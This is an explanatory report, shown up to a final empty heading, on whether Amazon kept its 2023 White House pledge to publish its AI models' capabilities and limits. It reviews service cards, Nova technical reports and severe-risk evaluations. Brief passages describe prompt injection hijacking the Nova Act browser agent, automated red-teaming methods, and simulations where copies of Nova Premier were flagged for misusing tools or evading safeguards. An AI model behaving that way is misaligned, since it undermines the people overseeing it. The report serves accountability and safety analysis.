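# Amazon's 2023 White House pledge to report AI capabilities and limitations publicly

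## What Amazon promised, and what it says it did

On July 21, 2023, seven American technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on how they would develop and release artificial intelligence. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the commitments concerned safety testing, security and research. In the sixth, on public reporting, each company promised to publish what its models can do, where they fail, and what people should and should not use them for.

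Amazon signed the pledge as both a maker and a seller of AI. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that customers can use to build many products. Some come from other companies, such as Anthropic. Amazon's own models are the Titan family, from 2023, and the Nova family, from December 2024.

The Associated Press (2023) reported on the day of the agreement that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, called the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw and noted that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance. They also pointed out that public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments under which companies promised to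 make information public. Outsiders can therefore check this promise in a way they cannot check most of the others. A company could protect its model weights perfectly, for example, without leaving any public evidence that it had.

### The seven parts of the public reporting commitment

The White House published the full wording in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth commitment consists of a heading and one paragraph, and between them they give a report seven parts:

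- the capabilities of the model or system;
- its limitations, especially those that affect what it is suitable for;
- domains of appropriate use;
- domains of inappropriate use;
- the safety evaluations that the company carried out, including tests for dangerous capabilities;
- societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing that bears on whether the model is fit to deploy.

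Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or fail. Under the last item on the list, companies promise to publish the results, so a statement that red teaming took place is not enough. Under the first commitment, they also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. The only express exception is for tests of dangerous capabilities, which companies need to publish only to the extent that disclosure is responsible.

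The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", so a good report on a company's best-known model would not remove the need to report on its other significant releases. But the White House did not define "significant", and "public" presumably excludes a model that only selected customers can try. The pledge also set no deadline, so a company could publish a report months after releasing a model and still meet the pledge's wording, though the report would be of little help to people who had used the model in the meantime.

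The commitment prescribes no format, and Amazon has used two. One is the AI Service Card, which AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier* card defines as a web document covering a service's intended use cases, how it uses machine learning, and the main considerations in using it responsibly. The other is the model card, in which a developer describes a model, its test results and its safety work. For Nova, Amazon's researchers combined a model card with a longer technical report. Either kind of document could meet the commitment if it includes the seven parts.

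### Which models the scope clause covers

The words "within scope" in that sentence matter because, where the commitments mention particular models, the July text limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models that a new one would have to exceed are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Neither the White House's fact sheet nor its summary of the companies' duties includes this limit. Someone who read only the fact sheet would have thought Amazon was promising to report on its AI systems generally.

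Titan's inclusion is odd because the clause describes the listed models as already released, yet Amazon told the British government that October that it was still offering Titan Text to selected customers in a limited preview. Listing Titan put the July 2023 version outside the reporting duty. A later Titan model would have been covered only if it also surpassed GPT-4 and the other listed models.

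"Current" could mean current in July 2023, which would permanently fix the threshold at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, or current when each new model comes out, which would raise the threshold with every advance by a competitor.

The two readings lead to opposite results for Nova. In its December 2024 technical report, Amazon said that Nova Pro, the strongest text-producing model in the family at launch, scored 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI had reported 86.4% and 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Because the testing conditions differed, the half-point difference on MMLU is not meaningful, but the 22-point difference on HumanEval is. Nova Pro also accepts video and much longer inputs than GPT-4 did in July 2023. The White House didn't specify how to measure "overall" power, so the point is arguable, but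 against a fixed bar Nova Pro looks like a model that Amazon had pledged to report on in full. The two smaller models released with it, Nova Lite and Nova Micro, are harder to classify because they scored below GPT-4 on MMLU, at 80.5% and 77.6%, but above it on HumanEval.

If the bar rises with the industry's best models, Amazon would not have had to report on Nova Pro. The same Amazon report lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.3% on MMLU and 93.7% on HumanEval, ahead of Nova Pro on both. Amazon would also not have to report on any later text model until one surpassed every other company's.

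The bar for image models is lower: DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022. Amazon's published comparisons put its image generator, Nova Canvas, ahead of the successor model, DALL-E 3, on two automatic measures, so Canvas is fairly clearly in scope on the fixed reading. The clause names no video model, so there is no obvious model to compare with Nova Reel, Amazon's video generator.

The fixed reading fits the words better. The White House wrote of "currently released models" and listed them by name and version, which would be odd if the threshold were meant to move. In its own announcement that day, Amazon similarly described the commitments as concerning future models "overall more powerful than any currently released foundation models". Under the moving reading, the pledge would also bind at most one of the seven companies at any given time, the one with the most powerful model.

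The pledge could also be read as covering only frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its list of models is introduced as an example, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, took the announcement to be aimed explicitly at frontier models. A threshold fixed at 2023 levels would also eventually cover small, cheap models that nobody would call frontier. But it is not clear that this reading helps Amazon much, since the company evaluated the later and larger Nova Premier under its own Frontier Model Safety Framework, a 2025 policy that names severe risks and the tests a model must undergo before deployment.

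The White House changed the clause within two months, when eight more companies joined in September 2023. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) limited the commitments to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model, but kept the wording of the reporting commitment. This version is much easier to apply because nobody has to rank the whole industry. Under it, Amazon would owe a report on Nova Pro, which improved on Titan. But Amazon had signed in July, and nothing in the September document extends the new clause to the first seven signatories. The clause is useful mainly as a sign of what the White House considered a workable promise.

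Amazon did not cite the scope clause to excuse a missing report in its 2024 progress posts or in its 2025 reply to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute at New York University. It also published a card for Titan Text Premier, although the July text probably did not require one on either reading.

### Whether the pledge is still in force

The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. "Intend" is weaker than "will," and the text does not specify whose regulations count, or whether a law that covers one commitment would end that one alone. It also does not mention changes of government. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues observed, this did not undo the companies' commitments. Whether the sixth commitment still applies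 therefore depends on whether a later rule now covers substantially the same issues.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest in subject matter. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to draw up technical documentation and tell businesses that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. This applies to Amazon where it offers its models in the EU. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must give most of this information only to customers and, on request, to regulators. The main thing they must publish is a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce severe risks. Under the Act's accompanying code of practice, which Amazon has signed, they report on this to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risk.

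California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to post a transparency report when they release one. The report must give the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements partly overlap with Amazon's pledge, but the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Amazon left the training compute out of its 2024 Nova report, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any Nova model exceeds that threshold. The law also has no general requirement to report on bias or ordinary performance limitations, which are a large part of what Amazon promised to report in 2023.

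The newest federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not bind Amazon. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that, under its terms, developers of frontier models should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and because the auditors report to the board, it does not oblige even signatories to publish a model's limitations. Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The same six companies were involved when the signatories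 set dates for hiring auditors and reviewing controls that December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

None of these rules covers substantially the same issues as the sixth commitment, at least if those issues include public access, so by its own terms the pledge is still in effect. No federal statute has replaced it, and for most of its seven parts it remains the main public promise that anyone can hold Amazon to.

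### Amazon's account of its own compliance

When it made the pledge in July 2023, Amazon called the commitments "forward-looking" and said they aligned with its existing approach. It offered its AI Service Cards as an example of its tools for responsible use. Amazon had launched those cards at its re:Invent conference in 2022, months before the pledge. They can still count as fulfilling it, but the timing makes it hard to say how much of Amazon's later documentation would have appeared without the pledge.

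Titan did not yet have a card. In its submission to the British government's AI safety summit that October, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon said it was using the preview period to develop one. It also said that, based on its current evaluations, the Titan models posed no added safety risk over a baseline such as internet access alone. The submission describes the kinds of tests behind that conclusion at some length but gives no results.

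In February 2024, an AWS policy director told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we have aligned to the White House commitments", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca (2024). Fuller accounts came around the pledge's first anniversary. AWS announced an update on its responsible AI work at its New York summit on July 10, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024). The AWS post, *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), looks the most like a compliance report, but it never mentions the White House, and the "commitment" in its title is Amazon's own. On reporting, it cites the Titan Text Premier card from that May and a total of more than ten AI Service Cards. It also says that Titan Text had been through several rounds of red teaming on safety, security, privacy, veracity and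 fairness, but it omits what the testers found, which is the part the pledge covers.

In a separate policy post from the same period, Amazon does connect the cards to the commitments. Looking back on the year since it joined, it claimed "significant progress" on transparency, among other things, and again cited the cards, this time for explaining the limitations of AWS services to customers. The pledge applies to each model, but the total covers cards for all of AWS's AI and machine learning services, so it does not show which foundation models had one. That December, AWS (2024) announced cards for the first Nova models and two more Titan models, which filled some of the gaps.

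The most direct request came from the Brennan Center, which wrote to Amazon and other signatories on December 18, 2024, for a study of their progress. It asked each company to describe its specific efforts on each numbered commitment. Google answered commitment by commitment. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025), sent on January 28, twelve days after the deadline, was four paragraphs of general description. It covers data security, red teaming of the Nova models with outside companies, membership of industry bodies, and watermarks for generated images and video. Transparency appears once, in a list of the eight dimensions of Amazon's approach to responsible AI. The reply mentions no service card, technical report or other public document on what a model can and cannot do.

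When an outside group asked Amazon in writing how it was keeping each of its promises, the company gave no answer on the sixth. This was probably carelessness, since Amazon had published its Nova cards the month before and had good reason to mention them.

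## What the service cards and technical reports contain

Besides the service cards and technical reports, Amazon's researchers have published separate evaluations since 2025 of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Amazon cited all three kinds of document in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an OECD-hosted questionnaire on AI practices, when asked whether it publishes its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The *Nova Pro* page in AWS's developer documentation is labeled a "model card", but it is a specification sheet with a launch date, a license and a link to the service card.

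### Inside a service card

AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* card is a good example because it covers a single, fairly strong model. Amazon reported that Nova 2 Lite surpassed Nova Premier, its former flagship, at multi-step problem-solving. The card applies to the release of December 2, 2025, and runs to several thousand words. It has the same main parts as the older Titan Text Premier card: an overview, intended uses and limitations, the design of the service, and deployment advice.

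In the overview, AWS defines an answer as "effective" if a skilled human judge finds that it does not contradict the prompt, contains nothing toxic, includes the key information and reads well. AWS does not give the share of answers that meet this standard. It tells customers to set their own standard and measure how often answers meet it.

The card then works through an example in which an online shop turns a list of product features into a short description of Amazon Basics trash bags. The prompt and the model's answer are identical to those in AWS's May 2024 card for Titan Text Premier, where the example concerned another model, Titan Text Express. Two models from different generations are very unlikely to write the same three sentences, so the sample answer in the Nova card probably didn't come from Nova.

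Some limitations in the card are specific to this model. It supports more than 200 languages, but AWS optimized it for 15 of them and says the safety guardrails are "intended for use in optimized languages only". This is probably the most useful warning in the card, because a company that deploys the model in Polish, for example, should not assume that the guardrails work. AWS also discloses that customers cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning, although they pay for it, and advises anyone who needs to audit that reasoning to plan accordingly.

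Much of the rest is true of any language model. Nova 2 Lite "may produce inaccurate or inappropriate content", its answers can change when a user slightly rewords a question, and it can sound more confident than it should. AWS did not design it to give medical, legal or financial advice. These statements are correct but wouldn't help a customer choose between Nova 2 Lite and a competitor, and AWS doesn't identify any kind of task at which this model is unusually weak.

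The card is also vague about which uses suit the model. AWS's examples of suitable systems include chat assistants, content moderation, prediction and cybersecurity, which excludes very little. For inappropriate uses, AWS mostly refers readers to the EU's AI Act and its own acceptable use policy. The user guide for the first Nova models is more concrete. Its *Responsible use* page lists material that Amazon moderates, including malware, self-harm and the trade in alcohol and tobacco. But this list covers content for the model to avoid, whereas the pledge covers domains in which people should not use the model.

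The *Amazon Nova Act* card, also from December 2025, is more specific. It covers an agent that operates a web browser, and lists four main uses, such as filling in forms, and hard limits of 100 steps per task and 30 minutes per browser session. AWS warns that text planted on a web page could hijack the agent, says it "cannot guarantee" that the agent will deflect every such attack, and explains how to restrict the sites the agent can visit. AWS also forbids certain uses, including surveillance.

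The design part of the Nova 2 Lite card covers Amazon's dimensions of responsible AI but gives numbers only for safety and fairness. Under controllability, AWS explains that it shapes the model's behavior through training data and through filters on prompts and answers. Under explainability, it suggests asking the model to write out its steps. Under privacy, AWS says that it does not store customers' prompts or train on them, and that it designed the model to avoid requests for private information, but it reports no test of whether the model leaks such information. The governance entry describes internal processes, and the transparency entry lists places to find documentation.

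The last part gives practical advice on which settings to adjust, when to have a person review decisions, and why to retest after an update. An engineer would find it useful, though the pledge did not require it.

### The numbers in the cards

All the figures below are for one model, so none is an average over a family.

| Subject | Titan Text Premier, May 2024 | Nova 2 Lite, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
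| Harmful content | 0.68% harmful responses on a proprietary set; size not given | Over 98% safe responses to 6,400 proprietary prompts |
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 2.1% on the same set | No figure |
| Toxicity | 72% accuracy on CivilComments, a public set of labeled comments | Over 95% safe responses to 8,500 proprietary prompts |
| Fairness | 91% accuracy on BBQ, a public test of bias; bias score of 4.6%, where zero is neutral | 95.8% safe responses to 1,400 proprietary prompts |
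| Factual accuracy | 90% on BoolQ, about 16,000 public yes-or-no questions | No figure |
| Accuracy with retrieved documents | 85% correct, 94% faithful to the documents, 89% of citations accurate; size not given | No figure |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.80 and 0.96 out of 1 on two public datasets | No figure |
| Privacy | No figure | No figure |

The Nova 2 Lite percentages are high, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how hard the prompts were. Even at these percentages, the model may have given more than 100 unsafe answers in the first test, more than 400 in the second and about 60 in the third. The toxicity figure describes the model together with its safety filters. AWS reports that the Nova Act agent blocked 96.4% of harmful prompts and 99.5% of prompts involving stereotypes, but does not give the number of prompts in either test.

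The table does not show that Titan was safer than Nova 2 Lite, because the tests were different and Titan's included harmless prompts, which would lower the rate of harmful responses. The reporting did get worse. The rate of wrongful refusals is missing for Nova 2 Lite, which matters a great deal because a model that refused every request would score 100% on all three of its tests. The fairness test is also narrower than the one it replaced. It measures whether the model resists attempts to draw out biased statements, whereas BBQ also tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when answering a question.

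In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS explains how it calculates a robustness score in nearly the same words as in the Titan card, but leaves out the score. It also dropped Titan's 84% success rate at completing tasks with outside tools in 176 complex conversations, and the estimate that each round of red teaming and fixes cut highly undesired answers by 3.5% on average. The new card also omits the examples of Titan's mistakes. Titan might answer eight when asked how many integers are bigger than -1 and smaller than -10, and it might make up a biography for a person who doesn't exist. An ordinary reader probably learned more about the model's limits from those examples than they could from any general warning.

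A small edit suggests that the change was deliberate. In the Titan card, AWS promised "examples of test results to illustrate our methodology". In the matching sentence of the Nova 2 Lite card, it promised only "an overview of our methodology". The Nova wording had already appeared in Amazon's October 2025 G7 report, including the words "In this service card", so Amazon had probably copied it from the card for an earlier Nova model.

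In the Titan card, AWS put the wrong product name in the line that identified the release, and several passages on limitations ran together so badly that they made no sense. The Nova 2 Lite card is much cleaner, gives the size of its test sets, and covers newer features such as web search.

Amazon has a reasonable case for keeping the cards practical. When AWS announced the first Nova cards, it described them as "a single place" where customers could find intended uses, limitations and advice, and a long research report would serve that purpose badly. AWS also argues that results from one setting carry over poorly to another. Both cards give the example of two companies that use the same model to summarize meetings, one from automatic transcripts and the other from typed notes. Their error rates will differ, so each should run its own tests.

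That is good advice, but it supports using public test sets more than it supports omitting results. A lack of space doesn't explain the omission either, since AWS cut most of the scores but kept the text about trash bags.

### What the technical reports add

Amazon's technical reports are much stronger on capabilities. The report on the first Nova models compares them with competitors on eight text benchmarks, plus tests of images, video, long documents and software tool use. It gives margins of error for many of the scores and prints the prompts, so other researchers can try to reproduce the results.

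The comparisons also include tests on which Amazon's models scored lower than competitors. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nova Pro scored 46.9% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.0%. *Amazon Nova Premier* (2025), a short addendum to the first report, reports that Nova Premier fixed 42.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures reveal more about the models' weaknesses than most of the limitations in the service cards. Neither report has a section on limitations or uses to avoid, so readers have to infer them from the tables.

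The safety sections of both reports are almost entirely in words. In the first, Amazon names three public benchmarks that it used to test for bias, toxicity and unsafe responses to images, but gives no scores. In the Nova Premier report, it also names three public benchmarks without giving scores. Because these tests are public, scores would have let readers compare Nova with other companies' models.

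Red teaming gets more space. Amazon's staff developed more than 300 attack techniques and tried them alone and in combination. An automated system supplemented this work. It started from prompts that people had flagged as likely to cause trouble, had a language model write variations, and used the successful ones to write the next batch.

Amazon also hired outside testers, citing its White House commitment as the reason, and it names them and describes their work:

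- ActiveFence, a content moderation company, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories.
- Deloitte asked 30 questions to find out whether the model could help someone develop or use biological weapons.
- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the model on 39 hazardous chemicals and ran 1,810 prompts about the hazard ratings of common ones.
- Nemesys Insights, a security consultancy, gave teams drawn from eight experts six hours to plan an attack with radioactive cobalt or the smuggling of highly enriched uranium.

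This account describes the methods in unusual detail but gives almost no results. Amazon says that Deloitte probed further where the model had replied with "potentially concerning information", so there were evidently some such replies. Amazon does not give their number or content, and says only that it used testers' feedback to improve the models. The Nova Premier report adds another testing firm, Innodata, and new scenarios such as sabotage at a nuclear plant, and concludes that the model is below Amazon's threshold in each area of severe risk. The two reports mostly describe the work rather than the results that Amazon had promised.

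### The risk evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon published some of the missing results in a separate paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). It reports tests of the model in the framework's three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. The evaluation in each area combined automated benchmarks with tests or reviews by people.

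The thresholds are high. A model meets the weapons threshold only if it gives expert-level guidance, beyond what public sources offer, that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model could give an attacker real help without meeting this threshold.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, Nova Premier scored 84% and 66%, only slightly above Nova Pro. It improved on Nova Pro much more at finding errors in laboratory procedures, from 34% to 48% on one benchmark and from 10% to 23% on another. Nemesys then selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Nova Premier refused 17%, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 prompts directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model definitely should not answer, and the paper reports a resulting failure rate of 61%. The experts scored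 the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

The 61% figure is the most informative safety result in any of these documents, and the least flattering. Amazon's earlier technical report summed up its weapons testing by saying that deployment did "not pose an elevated security risk". That summary and the 61% figure are both compatible with a model that remains below the threshold, but readers could not have guessed the figure from the summary. The figure also shows how much results can depend on the choice of prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about the high safe-response rates in the service cards, even though those are for other models.

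In the cyber tests, Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but was no better at solving 40 hacking exercises. Amazon's own security staff also tried to use it to write malware and find unknown software flaws, and judged it within the threshold. Amazon attributes several of the model's failures in the exercises to safety filters or cautious training. If that is right, the tests are weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around those protections.

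For automated research, Amazon asked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, to review the model's work on six engineering tasks. METR found that every solution either did not work or was well below the reference solution. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed. Other models judged whether the copies misused tools or evaded safeguards, and flagged 56% of the scenarios for Nova Premier and 33% for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues write that none of this behavior crossed a critical threshold, but do not describe any of it. METR noted that safety filters had been on during the simulations and recommended repeating some tests with them off, in case the filters had hidden the model's real abilities.

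The paper concludes that Nova Premier is safe for public release and says the external reviewers "concur". But METR's finding covered only automated research, and Nemesys's covered only weapons.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a second evaluation, this time of Nova 2 Lite, with a much larger Nemesys study of nearly 800 participants. Nemesys placed the model below the weapons threshold overall but found a "meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain". Help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, though the paper does not give the size of the effect. Nova 2 Lite also scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists.

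The service card for the same model includes none of this. In the card, AWS writes that it sees "no indications" that Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about such weapons, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. The sentence is almost identical to one in the 2024 Titan card. AWS may have written the card before the study finished, or may believe the new filters solved the problem. Either way, a customer who relied on the card as the "single place" to learn about the model's risks would miss the most serious one Amazon's testers found.

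### Coverage of the seven parts

Together, Amazon's documents address every part of the commitment to some degree, but no single document covers them all. They provide the least evidence on the results of adversarial testing. The risk evaluations in the table are for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite.

| Part of the commitment | Where Amazon addresses it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Technical reports; service cards list features | With numbers, including comparisons with competitors |
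| Limitations | Service cards | Mostly in words. Numbers for technical limits such as input size; error rates on factual questions only in the Titan card |
| Appropriate uses | Service cards | In words only; broad for Nova 2 Lite, specific for Nova Act |
| Inappropriate uses | Service cards and the policies they link to | In words only |
| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Service cards for everyday harms; risk evaluations for severe ones | With numbers. The safety sections of the two Nova 1 technical reports are in words only |
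| Societal risks, such as bias | Fairness sections of the service cards | One number for Nova 2 Lite, from a proprietary test; privacy in words only |
| Results of adversarial testing | Risk evaluations; a few figures in the service cards | Some numbers for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. For the first Nova models, the technical report describes the methods but gives almost no results |

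## Which models were documented, and how soon

Since December 2024, Amazon has published service cards much faster than before. AWS sold its Titan image generator for more than seven months before publishing a card for it, but published cards for the first Nova models within a day of their release. Evaluations of severe risks seem to have come out one to three months after the models.

The table shows when each main model became generally available and when its documents appeared, with the gap in parentheses. A gap given as a range or a maximum means only the month of publication is clear. "Unknown" means the date, and in some cases the document's existence, is unclear. Amazon adopted its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, so older models have no evaluation under it.

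| Model | General release | Service card | Technical report | Severe-risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Text Embeddings | Sept. 28, 2023 | Dec. 4, 2024 (433 days) | Unknown | Older than framework |
| Titan Text Lite and Express | Nov. 29, 2023 | Late Nov. 2023 (within days) | Unknown | Older than framework |
| Titan Image Generator, version 1 | April 23, 2024 | Dec. 4, 2024, for version 2 (225 days) | Unknown | Older than framework |
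| Titan Text Premier | May 7, 2024 | May 2024 (at most 24 days) | Unknown | Older than framework |
| Titan Image Generator, version 2 | Aug. 6, 2024 | Dec. 4, 2024 (120 days) | Unknown | Older than framework |
| Nova Micro, Lite, Pro, Canvas and Reel | Dec. 3, 2024 | Dec. 4, 2024 (1 day) | Dec. 2024 (at most 28 days) | Older than framework |
| Nova Sonic | April 8, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
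| Nova Premier | April 30, 2025 | Added to an existing card, date unknown | 2025, day unknown | July 2025 (62–92 days) |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Oct. 28, 2025 | Oct. 28, 2025 (0 days) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova 2 Lite | Dec. 2, 2025 | Dec. 2, 2025 (0 days) | Unknown | Jan. 2026 (30–60 days) |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Dec. 2, 2025 | Date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nova Act | Dec. 2, 2025 | Dec. 2025 (at most 29 days) | Unknown | Unknown |
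| Ergo | Dec. 1, 2026 | Unknown; model card Dec. 1, 2026 (0 days) | Unknown | Unknown |

The zeros don't necessarily mean that AWS put a card online on release day, because each card's "as of" date identifies the release it describes, not necessarily the day the card was published. AWS's documentation isn't always reliable for release dates either. Its list of Amazon models gives October 31, 2025 as the launch date of Nova Premier, six months after the model became generally available, and March 2025 for Nova Sonic, which Amazon announced in April.

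### Titan models that waited for a card

The Titan Text card that Amazon had promised the British government came out on time, around the general release of the Lite and Express models in November 2023.

AWS took much longer to document the image generator. Amazon offered a preview in November 2023 and made the first version generally available the following April. In July 2024, when AWS cited its total of more than ten service cards, the image generator had been on sale for about eleven weeks and had no card. AWS announced one in December, together with the cards for the first Nova models. By then the first version was out of date, and AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* card applies only to version 2.

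Titan Image Generator is probably the clearest case of late reporting. The pledge's threshold for image models was low enough that the model may well have been covered, and people were using it to make realistic pictures throughout the delay. Customers had ordinary product documentation, but instructions for operating a model don't adequately describe its limits. The card contains warnings that would have helped from the start, for example that the model may draw human faces and bodies incorrectly and usually cannot produce more than a few legible words.

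The gap for Titan Text Embeddings is even longer, but it matters less because the July 2023 commitments were limited to generative models. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it, and doesn't generate text.

### Nova from launch to risk evaluation

Amazon released five Nova models on December 3, 2024, and AWS announced their cards the next day. One card covers Micro, Lite and Pro, while Canvas and Reel each have their own. The Titan image card from the same batch has an "as of" date of December 3, so AWS had probably prepared the whole set for launch day. The technical report came out the same month, so a company deciding in January 2025 whether to build on Nova Pro could have read both the card and the report first.

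AWS did not give Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, a separate card. AWS's list of models links Premier to the card for Micro, Lite and Pro, and Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study site for an AWS certification, also describes the four models as sharing one card. The card's web address still names only the original three. AWS evidently added Premier to the card at some point, but it is unclear whether it did so on launch day or months later.

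The technical report for Premier dates from 2025, but its exact publication date is also unclear. It included Amazon's conclusion that the model was below the company's thresholds for severe risk. If the report came out at launch, customers had that conclusion from the start but had to wait for most of the evidence.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, the separate risk evaluation by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, contains that evidence. It reached a preprint server in July 2025, 62 to 92 days after the model's release. Amazon also hosts a copy, and the gap would be shorter if it posted that copy earlier. AWS set September 14, 2026 as the model's end-of-life date, 502 days after its release, so customers seem to have gone without the evaluation for between an eighth and a fifth of the time the model was on sale.

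The delay in publication does not mean that Amazon released the model untested. In its submission to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon wrote that it puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches its risk thresholds, which it could hardly do without testing first. Writing up the results takes time, particularly when outside experts have to agree to the wording and some details are too dangerous to publish. But Amazon was confident enough in its results to release the model, so it could presumably have published a short summary of the figures on the same day.

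Amazon documented Nova 2 Lite on a similar schedule, with a card dated to its release and a risk evaluation the next month. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe Lite as the model from the Nova 2 series that Amazon made generally available, which may be why Amazon published a risk evaluation for it even though its name suggests a minor product.

Amazon offered Nova Act, its browser agent, to developers as a research preview on March 31, 2025, 246 days before general release, and the current card is from December. The report was prompt if counted from general release but took eight months if counted from the preview, unless AWS had an earlier card that it has since replaced. A preview open to outside developers is at least partly a public release, and a web agent can do damage at that stage too.

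### Service cards before the pledge

AWS (2022) launched its first three service cards on November 30, 2022, 233 days before Amazon signed the White House commitments. They covered services that match faces, read identity documents and transcribe recorded English, and none of these was a foundation model.

In a longer post on its machine learning blog, AWS (2022) wrote that it wanted to provide "the transparency that customers are asking for". The news site VentureBeat presented the cards as a response to what rivals were already doing in the headline of its report, *AWS AI Service Cards signal Amazon's responsible AI catch-up*. It also recalled that Amazon had disputed a 2019 study which found that the company's facial recognition struggled to identify the gender of people with darker skin. Amazon therefore had commercial and reputational reasons to publish cards well before the 2023 pledge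 added a political one.

Titan Text would probably have received a card without the pledge, because AWS was adding cards for its other AI services at the same time, including a toxic speech detector and a tool that drafts clinical notes. The long wait for the image card also suggests that the pledge put little pressure on AWS. The pledge could still have led Amazon to extend the cards to foundation models, since the Titan Text card appeared four months after the signing.

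Krishna, Memelli and colleagues trace the severe-risk evaluations to the framework that Amazon published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That framework followed promises that companies had made in Seoul the year before, which were separate from the White House pledge. The pledge most clearly influenced Amazon's hiring of outside red teams, which is a change in testing more than in reporting.

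### Alexa+, Rufus and Amazon Q

Most people who use Amazon's AI do so through products like Alexa+, the generative version of its voice assistant, or the shopping assistant Rufus, rather than through the AWS console. Office workers may use Amazon Q, an assistant that AWS sells to businesses. It is not clear whether any of the three has a public document comparable to a service card. Rufus and Amazon Q were on the market by December 2024, but the cards AWS announced that month did not cover either one.

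According to AWS's *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024), an accredited body certified AWS under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly, and the certificate covers Amazon Q Business and three other services. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for handling risk, but an office worker could not learn from it which questions the assistant tends to get wrong.

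A card for an underlying model wouldn't adequately document a shopping assistant built on it either. AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* card applies only to use through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service where developers rent models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* card has the same limit and says that some of its content does not apply to models on Amazon's own Nova website. Such a card would be an even weaker guide to a shopping assistant, which has its own instructions, data and filters.

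Whether this breaks the pledge depends on how one reads it. The pledge requires a report when a company releases a significant new model, and an assistant built on models that already have reports may not count. But companies agreed to describe the capabilities and limitations of the "model or system", and Alexa+ is a system. The narrower reading is more natural for deciding when a report is due, but it leaves the largest group of users with the least information.

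### Revised cards and retired models

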